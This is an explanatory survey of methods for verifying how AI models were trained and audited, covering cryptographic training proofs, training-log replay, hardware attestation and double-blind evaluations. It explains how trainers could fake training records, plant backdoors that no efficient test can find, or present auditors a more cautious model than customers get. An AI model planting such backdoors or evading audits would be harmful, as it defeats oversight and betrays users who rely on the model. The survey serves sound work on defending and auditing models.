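Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. In each step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the software calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. One sentence in the data may slightly change billions of weights, but thousands of later steps change them again, and the final weights include no record of what changed them.

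An auditor with the data and the code can rarely verify how a model was trained by training it again and comparing the results. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, explain that identical code and data can produce different weights on a second run, and that repeating a large run costs too much. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic solves only the first problem.

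With a cryptographic proof, the auditor would not have to repeat the training run, but the trainer would have to prove far more arithmetic than for a single answer. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The finished model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to read a 1,000-token text, so training it took as much arithmetic as reading roughly 47 billion such texts. If proving the training took only 70 to 95 times as much chip time as the training itself, the same ratio FlashProve achieves for reading text, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion.

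The multiple would probably be higher. For each matrix product used to make a prediction, training needs two more to compute the corrections (the backward pass). The proof must also cover the running averages kept from one step to the next, and as Allen and colleagues note, training often involves random choices too. An early system, *zkDL* (2023), handled image models with tens of millions of weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier.

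### Proof-of-learning and its failures

Before such proofs existed for deep networks, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed a much simpler method in which the trainer logs the settings, the order of the batches and regular snapshots of the weights. A verifier picks a few intervals between snapshots, preferring those in which the weights changed most. For each one, the verifier reruns the training from the first snapshot and checks that the result is close to the next. Faking a log was supposed to take at least as much computation as honest training.

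Critics soon described fakes that took less work. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) argued that a cheat could invent the snapshots first and then adjust the training examples until each snapshot appeared to lead to the next. The log did not prevent this because the trainer had not committed to the data in advance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which Jia co-wrote, noted that the inventors of one of the 2021 attacks had never got it to work, but found further weaknesses in the method. Xia, Xu and Wang conclude in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that any tolerance for rounding lets a cheat build up many small changes unnoticed.

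### A blueprint for the largest runs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit judged that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle long training runs of models with billions of weights. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang replied that this is true only if the trainer tries to prove everything. They cite an estimate that full proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They propose instead to prove randomly chosen parts of a record that the trainer can no longer change.

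The blueprint covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Nobody has built the system yet. It would work like this:

1. Before the run, the trainer publishes a commitment to the data, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification fixes the architecture, the number formats, the order of the arithmetic and the random seeds.
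2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the commitment to a real computation.
3. During the run, the trainer's chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that means hashing about 35 GB per step. Each step's hashes join a chain, so the trainer cannot alter an earlier step without changing everything after it.
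4. A device that the auditor controls hashes the data that the servers send each other.
5. After the trainer closes the record and the auditor signs it, the auditor reveals a random seed that it had committed to before the run. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the trainer must prove.
6. The trainer reloads the stored weights, reruns the chosen steps and proves that the chosen numbers match the record, follow from the specified arithmetic and agree with the network traffic.

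The auditor sees only a hash of the specification. This is an advantage because, as Balan and colleagues point out, earlier proofs of training reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

The trainer must keep enough information to answer the auditor's challenges. One copy of the weights takes up about 810 GB, so keeping the last 100 steps requires 81 TB. To answer questions about any step in the run, the trainer must either store every copy or recompute the missing ones exactly. If it cannot produce a number the auditor has chosen, the auditor rejects the run, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could claim to have lost the data that would expose it.

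FlashProve and Sable prove a whole-number version of a model, but the blueprint proves the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed. This makes matrix products much harder to check. Freivalds' quick test compares two ways of calculating the same result, but floating-point rounding makes the results differ even when the product is right, so the auditor checks a random sample of the product's entries instead. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss them all is about 10^−20. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, the probability is about 1 per cent. If one entry in a million is wrong, the checks will almost certainly miss the error.

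### Why the trainer's own record is not enough

Hashes stop the trainer from changing the record later, but they do not show that the record describes what the data centre actually did. If a trainer declares 100,000 steps and then runs another 50,000 without recording them, every proof still succeeds because all the recorded steps are genuine. The trainer could also run an honest training job on a few servers as a decoy while the other servers train a different model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without an independent witness, a trainer could even make up consistent commitments for "phantom computations".

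The network device makes such false accounts much harder to keep up. Servers that train a model together have to exchange results at every step, so the device can count the exchanges and would reveal that a trainer who reported 100,000 steps had run 150,000. It also hashes what the servers send. When the auditor asks about a number that one server passed to another, the trainer must prove that the same number appears at the right place in the recorded traffic.

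The device has to cover every link between servers, or the trainer can use any uncovered links. It also can't detect data moving between chips inside one server, so a model small enough to train on a single server would produce no traffic for it to record.

The auditor could install a separate device, or rely on network cards in the trainer's servers to sign what they observe. The cards would be easier to deploy, but they protect less against tampering with their software or supply chain. The blueprint's security analysis does not cover a trainer who colludes with whoever controls the device.

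### What the estimates rest on

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the blueprint would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the trainer's costs, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making training repeatable to the last bit. They measured how much this slowed training for a model with 7 billion weights on one server with eight chips. The slowdown was 1.6 per cent for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent for texts of 8,192 tokens.

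Xia and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown. Their system also needs exactly repeatable training, and training a 7-billion-weight model this way took 13.4 per cent longer with texts of 512 tokens and 49.9 per cent longer with 2,048. They used different chips and software and a different kind of training, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the low estimate seems to depend on careful engineering. Large runs also usually split individual layers across several chips, and nobody has a fast, repeatable way to combine the results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could add another 6 to 10 per cent, although they expect less in practice.

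The proofs are a separate expense. Proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The suggested audit includes ten full steps and more than 10,000 smaller checks, and would cost $326,000 in total, or a third of 1 per cent of the training budget. It would not reach the level of detection in the blueprint's security analysis, which assumes that the auditor samples 1,000 steps. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of that size would miss them all about four times in 100,000. But proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, or 14 per cent of the budget. Even then, if only one step in 100,000 were false, the audit would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

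Checking only how much computation the run used would cost an auditor far less, an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, because large discrepancies are easy to find. If the trainer used ten times as much data as it declared, nine out of ten batches would be missing from the commitment, and two random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing this.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable prototype would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. Their estimate depends on progress with thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has done in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights. If there is a fundamental obstacle, they would have to redesign the protocol.

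Hardware faults are another open problem. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would probably contain between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. These errors could make an honest trainer fail a check, and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off tampering as a hardware fault.

The first version would also leave out:

- mixture-of-experts models, because the trainer cannot specify in advance which parts of the network will handle each token;
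- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts that it generated itself, so the proof would have to cover the attempts and the scores as well;
- runs spread over several data centres;
- traffic between chips inside one server.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say these could be added without a new design, but the omissions are large. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixtures of experts, and the blueprint acknowledges that the most capable models increasingly rely on both this architecture and reinforcement learning.

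### What researchers have built

The working systems are much smaller, and most of them cover fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. One is VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first presented as *zkLoRA*. The table compares it with two newer systems, using their developers' own measurements.

| System | What it checks | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the auditor sees |
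|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | All the arithmetic in a fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 s to prove a step with one example | A proof |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 s for the main operations | A score and a proof |
| ReplayAudit | Randomly chosen fine-tuning steps | 7 billion weights for a full audit | Training 13 to 50 per cent slower, plus the audit | The weights and data for those steps |

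VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues, proves that fine-tuning with LoRA was done correctly. LoRA reduces the number of weights to train by leaving each large matrix of weights unchanged and learning two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, while two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows, have about 65,000 between them. The trainer still has to run the whole model forwards and backwards to work out how to adjust the thin matrices, and the proof must cover all of that computation. VeriLoRA does this with sum-checks and lookup tables, much as DeepProve does for a model's answers.

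On one A100 chip, VeriLoRA took 122 seconds to prove a training step for the smallest model, which has 3 billion weights, and 249 seconds for the slowest, which has 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than four seconds, but preparing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Each step used a single training example. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, the proofs for a modest run of, say, 300 steps with 32 examples each would take about two weeks for the smallest model and four for the slowest, not counting the commitments.

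A trainer could also compute every step correctly but choose the examples selectively. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* addresses this with a rule that draws each batch from the committed data using a shared random seed, so the trainer cannot choose which examples to skip or repeat. It also combines the proofs of all the steps into one.

#### Proving a result instead of the run

Some proofs cover only one property of the training, such as privacy. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one in which the trainer proves at each step that it limited the influence of each training example and added the promised amount of random noise. Even these proofs can be slow, and Liang and colleagues cite one that took around 100 hours for a model trained on a small collection of images.

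zkLLMPoT avoids the training steps altogether. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and the trainer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves the score. The proof takes the same time whether the training had a thousand steps or a million.

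The "PoT" in the name stands for proof of training, but the system does not prove how the model was trained. A company that stole the weights could produce the same proof. A score can still give some evidence about the training data. If a model predicts a passage from a book unusually well, the book may have been in that data, although the model may have learned the passage from other texts that quote it. Liang and colleagues timed only the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

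#### Replaying sealed records

ReplayAudit revives the idea behind proof-of-learning but requires the replayed training to match the original exactly. During fine-tuning, the provider commits to the training state at every step and regularly saves a full checkpoint. After the provider seals the record, the auditor picks random steps, restores the checkpoint before each one and reruns the training from there. In tests with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, and sees the weights and data for the steps it checks.

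If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 200 steps and ten checks, this is 5 per cent for one false step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking suspicious steps more often. The provider reports the model's error and the size of the weight change at every step, and the auditor samples mostly from the steps with the most unusual reports. The team planted false steps in 100-step runs and calculated how many checks would give a 90 per cent chance of picking one. When the provider had secretly used four times the agreed learning rate, which makes the weight changes larger, the method needed 12 checks instead of 37 in one test and 6 instead of 20 in another,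 cutting the audit time by 49 and 67 per cent respectively. When the provider had skipped updates, the reports did not look unusual, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than with purely random checks.

A real auditor would not know which kind of cheating to expect, so could not calculate the right number of checks this way. The provider also writes the reports, so it can make a false step look ordinary. The replay would expose a false report, but only if the auditor chose that step or a later step whose replay passes through it.

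In a test of a complete audit, the team planted three false steps in a 100-step training run of a 7-billion-weight model. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven, and rejected the eighth because the provider had reported a weight change of zero and the replay found a change of about 0.085. By then the audit had taken 145 seconds, about 40% of the 363 seconds that the training took. That share would be much smaller for a long run, because the number of checks depends mainly on the proportion of false steps.

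#### Records signed by hardware

AICert, a prototype from the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, relies on the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the software the server loads, then ties the training code, settings and data to the resulting weights in a signed certificate. If someone trains the model with different software or data, the certificate will not match.

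Aguirre and Millet demonstrated this only for fine-tuning, using public data and rented Microsoft servers, and no outsider had audited the software. They call the certificate unforgeable, but that depends on the security of the chip and of anyone with access to the server. They go too far in suggesting that a verifier could use it to confirm that the fine-tuning added no backdoor, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the project cannot yet detect poisoned data.

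### What a proved run can still hide

If someone has planted examples in the training data to give the model a backdoor, an honest trainer will process them as the specification requires, and every proof will succeed. Xia and colleagues state explicitly that their audit cannot detect harmful data that the parties committed to. The commitment fixes which data the trainer used, but someone still has to examine the data.

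When the data are secret, auditors can examine them only indirectly. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on those data, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. The blueprint similarly lets a trainer prove, from a random sample, that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the data. This helps limit a common kind of content but offers little protection against poisoning, because a limit of 0.1 per cent would still allow a million bad documents in a collection of a billion. An attacker can also test documents against the public classifier in advance and keep only those it does not flag.

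A training record, like a signature on a model file, is more useful after someone has discovered a backdoor than before. If the trainer has kept the data, investigators can search exactly what went into the model, and the trainer cannot substitute a cleaner dataset.

A trainer could also start from weights that it had already trained in secret, because the blueprint commits the trainer to its starting weights but doesn't prove that they were random. The proofs would then cover only the later training. To rule this out, the trainer would have to generate the starting weights by a public rule that others can check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this for a later version.

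The training record also does not cover what happens to the model afterwards. A developer can copy the final weights and fine-tune the copy on any data, while the proofs for the original remain valid. If the developer offers the altered copy to customers, they can detect the change by checking whether the model answering them matches the final commitment in the training record, but this check cannot detect a copy that the developer uses only in private.

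## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If the training records cannot rule out a backdoor, a customer may want to search the finished model for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors will escape any feasible search, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests. But with a secret key, the company can work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

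### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives a model and has to say whether it is clean or backdoored. Let p be the probability that the tester says "backdoored" when the model has a backdoor, and q the probability when an honest company trained it by the same procedure. Someone who guesses at random has p = q. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the gap

|p − q|

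is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as n grows, where n is a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The definition has two main versions. In black-box undetectability, the tester can only send inputs and look at the outputs, like a customer of a hosted model. In white-box undetectability, the tester also gets the architecture, all the weights and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because someone who has the weights can also run any test that uses only queries.

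### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The black-box result covers every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and their existence is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. Any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures, and the backdoor in the proof responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature made with the trainer's secret key. On every other input, the backdoored model gives the same answer as a clean one.

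The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another that is believed to be infeasible. Suppose a tester without the key found an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. If nobody can forge signatures in that scheme, no tester without the key can find such an input.

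Trying random inputs does not help find the backdoor. If a random input has a 2^−128 chance of triggering it, a trillion attempts have about a 3 in 10^27 chance of finding it. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help either. A bank employee who had collected a thousand altered applications still could not produce another, because each new one needs a new signature.

This backdoor is much easier to find for someone who can read the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the part of the model that checks signatures is plainly visible in them. A tester who saw it could reject the model but still could not trigger the backdoor.

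### Hiding a backdoor in readable weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only how the model combines that layer's outputs. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden pattern.

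A tester cannot notice the backdoor without also being able to tell whether a long list of numbers is truly random or contains the pattern. Given such a list, you could train a model with it in the usual way and hand the model to the tester. The model is clean if the numbers are truly random and backdoored if they contain the pattern, so the tester's answer about the model is also an answer about the list. A tester who said "backdoored" for 60 per cent of backdoored models and 50 per cent of clean ones would distinguish the two kinds of list with the same ten-point gap, which would be a breakthrough on the underlying mathematical problem.

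For random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. For ReLU networks, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements. Sparse PCA is presumed hard based on the presumed hardness of the planted clique problem, which is like finding a hidden group of people who all know one another in a huge network of random acquaintances.

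The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about a model from an untrusted trainer. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that small changes to the input could not fool. If that method allowed an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input could reverse its answer.

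### Valid proofs about a backdoored model

The bank's backdoored model would pass every check on its identity. The company's signature, a sealed chip's attestation and a proof of inference would all be valid, and two providers running the model would produce matching outputs.

All of these methods worked, but they show only which model ran and whether it ran correctly. The bank also wants to know how the model will behave on applications that nobody has tested. Accuracy tests give some evidence about typical applications, but the trigger inputs are so rare that they have almost no effect on the score.

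Identity checks still protect the bank if a stranger adds a backdoor to a signed model, but not if the model's developer planted it.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a trainer can plant such a backdoor, but not that anyone has done so. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence about whether anyone has, because a tester would find nothing until somebody used the backdoor. The definition also covers only what happens as n grows, so it does not specify how large a particular network must be before detection becomes infeasible.

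The white-box models from 2022 are also far simpler than a modern chatbot, and the backdoor in the Fourier version turned out to be weak. It is still undetectable, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as effective as the trainer's.

In later work, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in more realistic models: pre-trained image classifiers, including modern vision transformers. On one standard image dataset, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time. The gap between three existing detectors' results on backdoored and clean models averaged 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The proof of undetectability assumes that sparse PCA is hard and compares the backdoored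 model with a copy of the original with random noise added, so it does not apply to a tester who has the original weights. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and the larger drops could make anyone who knew the original accuracy suspicious.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks, in which even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a limited chance of telling backdoored models from clean ones. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, later layers to roughly preserve differences, and inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. This backdoor does the opposite of the bank's, letting the trainer change an input substantially while barely changing the output. A system that compares pictures by the model's outputs could therefore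 mistake an altered picture for the original.

If the first layer turns n input numbers into m, the gap between p and q is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and a first layer of 100 numbers, this limit is about 1 per cent. The team's demonstration used 784-pixel pictures of clothing and a first layer of 256 numbers. That gives a limit of 57 per cent, which guarantees very little. The team left the exact figure for future work.

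In separate tests on a single layer, the planted change moved the output hundreds of millions of times less than the best change that three search algorithms found. But a backdoor this strong no longer has the statistical guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient testers may still be unable to detect it, but they have not proved this.

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve for language models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended it to them using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that no one can tell from its code which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical and point out that even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled programs. A tester who found such a program in an ordinary chatbot would have good reason to be suspicious. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in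 Latent Space* describes another language-model backdoor, which no efficient tester can trigger even with access to the weights. It lacks full white-box undetectability, so a tester may still be able to detect that it exists.

| Result | Models covered | What the tester has | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, first result | Any | Queries | One-way functions exist |
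| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, second result | Random Fourier features; random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard; sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks and language models that contain scrambled programs | Weights | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights, but not the original's | Sparse PCA is hard |
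| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard, so outsiders cannot imitate it |

### Taking the random numbers away from the trainer

A trainer can plant the white-box backdoors of 2022, or the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The bank could prevent this by making sure the trainer does not choose these numbers. Publishing them after training is not enough, because malicious ones also look random.

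Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them together. In the last case, each server commits to a secret random number, then they all reveal their numbers and add them up, wrapping round at a fixed limit. If at least one server is honest, the total is random, because the others had to fix their numbers before seeing the honest server's. A dishonest server could still work out the total from the others' numbers and refuse to reveal its own, so the rules must also cover refusals.

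The trainer would then need a computationally demanding proof of training to show that it used these numbers and followed the agreed procedure. This defence assumes that the bank chooses the data and procedure and pays the company only for computing power. If the bank hires the company for its expertise, the company will make many of those choices and could use them to plant a different backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left that harder case open.

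### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem, compares removing a backdoor without first detecting it to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The difficulty is finding a procedure that does the same for backdoors in a model.

Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's answers. The hidden part of a signature-based backdoor does not affect the model's answer to any input the bank can produce, so training usually leaves it unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some tests, but not consistently.

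Another method, smoothing, runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that sets off the backdoor, that change has little effect on the result. But a trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that needs a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a trainer who wants to harm one particular applicant can corrupt the answers for all similar applications, so that the average is stable but wrong.

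Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model far from the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, and the bank does not trust the model's answer at 10. It queries the model at 4 and 7 and gets 13 and 19. The answer rises by 2 for each unit, so at 10 it should be 25, regardless of what the model outputs there. The bank repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm.

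With many input features, the method picks random points that lie on a line with the suspicious input. Each point on its own looks like a typical input, so the trainer cannot corrupt the model's answers at many of these points without making it noticeably less accurate. The bank can check the model's accuracy in advance with a few labelled examples. The defence needs no other assumption about the model and works even if the bank cannot see the weights.

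However, it relies on the strong assumptions that the correct answers lie close to a linear function and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. It also magnifies small errors in the model, and this effect grows with the number of features. With 100 features, the basic method guarantees an answer within one dollar only if the model is usually accurate to a twentieth of a cent. A version for curves described by polynomials magnifies errors by a factor of around 700 million for 100 features and degree three, ignoring constants. Another version produces an entire clean model, but only for yes-or-no questions whose answers depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree.

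These are also some of the easiest models for a bank to train itself. The linear method saves the bank from collecting about as many labelled examples as there are features, which matters only if examples are expensive.

No such method can work for every task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the correct answers have no structure, cleaning a model by querying it takes about as much data as training a new one. Language has a lot of structure, but nobody has described it precisely enough to apply these methods to a chatbot.

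## Outside audits of a secret model

No test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor, but tests can show how often a model gives dangerous advice or gets medical questions wrong. The developer of a commercial model will not give an outside auditor the weights. The auditor also wants to keep its questions secret from the developer, because later versions of the model might be trained on them and score well without being any better.

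Leaks of test questions seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of them in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to store an auditor's questions, but the auditor cannot check this, and the questions could still leak by accident.

### One sealed machine for two secrets

Trask and colleagues put the weights and the questions together in a trusted execution environment:

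1. The developer publishes a mock model that takes the same inputs as the real one, and the evaluator uses it to write the test software.
2. One side rents a server with a trusted execution environment. This gives that side only one special power, which is to switch the server off.
3. Both sides check the server's attestation against software that they have inspected.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each over an encrypted connection. The server runs only code that both sides have approved.
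5. The evaluator receives the overall results, and the server shuts down.

The developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets too. The developer can black out those parts, and the software then checks that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the server. This keeps the questions secret, but the hidden code can still change the answers. A developer could use it to make the audited model more cautious than the version its customers get.

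OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such arrangements, first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret model and five rows of a biology dataset as a stand-in for a secret test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two sides took 28 minutes to agree on the computation and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds of that.

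In August 2026 Google announced the first such tests of a commercial model, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. Google's announcement and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* show that organisations will entrust real secrets to this method, but neither gives the scores, so they provide no evidence of how safe the model is.

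The tests ran in Google's own cloud, which weakens the secrecy of the prompts because Google was the party that was not supposed to see them. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could read the data only by colluding with the chip maker, and they claim that it could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory. TEE.fail casts doubt on the second claim, because an attacker who steals a server's signing keys could trick an evaluator into sending its prompts to an unprotected machine. An evaluator with very sensitive prompts could insist on another company's cloud, but the developer would then have to worry about the secrecy of its weights.

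### Signing the score

Anyone outside the test still has to trust whoever reports the score. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the sealed machine signs the score. The software hashes the weights, the tokenizer and the test questions as it loads them, runs the test, and hashes the score. The processor then signs a report containing these hashes and a separate attestation from the graphics chip. Anyone who knows the right hash for the test can check, without seeing the weights, that the score came from those questions and from a model with the reported hash. This is called property attestation, because it certifies a property of the model and not just which software ran.

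The audit software adds little time to a long test. On a machine with its protection already switched on, a general-knowledge test of Llama-3.1-8B took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7 when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8 when they stayed on disk. The overhead is proportionally much larger for a single answer, because the software has to hash all the weights first. One answer took 43 seconds instead of 15, while a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227.

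Data on disk needs its own check because the machine's owner could alter it during the run. Training software reads the records in random order, which would change an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together. If three records become 3, 5 and 7, and the arithmetic wraps round at 11, their product of 105 becomes 6 in any order. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records on disk changes the result. PAL\*M wraps round at a 2,048-bit prime and takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. That hardly matters in fine-tuning, but it increased the time to prepare part of a book collection for training from 236 seconds to 379.

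The same method can certify how someone made a model. Quantising Llama-3.1-8B with a signed record of the original and the result took 813 seconds, compared with 774 seconds without the record. Such a record would let home users link a quantised file to the developer's signed weights without repeating the conversion, if they trusted the chip.

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which scores to publish, even if every score has a valid signature. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about two points above the average.

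As a partial remedy for single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier issue random numbers that soon expire, leaving the provider little time to try again. For test scores, the evaluator could decide in advance which run counts. Publishing signed results in a transparency log would help only if the developer had to log every run, including the bad ones.

### A language model that reads the private files

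Some audit questions can't be answered with a numerical score, such as whether a company's training code removes personal data or whether its software contains the safeguards its policy describes. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes that a language model inside sealed hardware read the private files and report only its verdict.

The owner of the files first hashes each one and signs the list. The auditing model's software starts in a trusted execution environment and attests to its own code, which everyone can inspect. The outside party has a second language model that breaks a broad question into simple ones. For each of these, the auditing model searches and reads the owner's files, then answers true, false, unsure or error. Every request and reply goes into a chain of hashes,

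Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, request, reply)

which begins with the signed list of files. The owner therefore cannot change a file during the audit, or later deny having shown it. The outside party gets signed answers without any explanation. The sealed machine also produces a full log of the model's reasoning, but only the owner can decrypt it.

The limit on answers protects the owner from an outsider who uses the questions to extract secrets. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to recover a 256-bit key, let alone a model's weights. But four such sessions could be enough for the key, so the owner must also limit the number of sessions.

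#### The test on 21 projects

Rowstron tested the system on the software behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The system answered five questions about each project: whether the code implemented the paper, whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results, whether it seemed complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

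The system found that 18 of the 21 projects implemented their papers, two did so partially, and one did not. As a negative control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each project, and the system answered "no" to both questions about the paper in all 21 cases. It can therefore tell a matching project from an unrelated one, but this is an easy case. A dishonest company would more likely present code that does almost everything the company claims. In one encouraging example of this harder kind, Rowstron ran the system on a draft of his own paper, and it reported that the code lacked the limits on questions that the draft described.

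The control also revealed a problem that Rowstron understates. The last three questions do not mention the paper, so the answers should have been the same both times, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20 per cent, which is correct only if the total includes the 42 answers about the papers. He says the changed answers were mostly borderline, and recommends reading the full verdicts instead of relying on one word.

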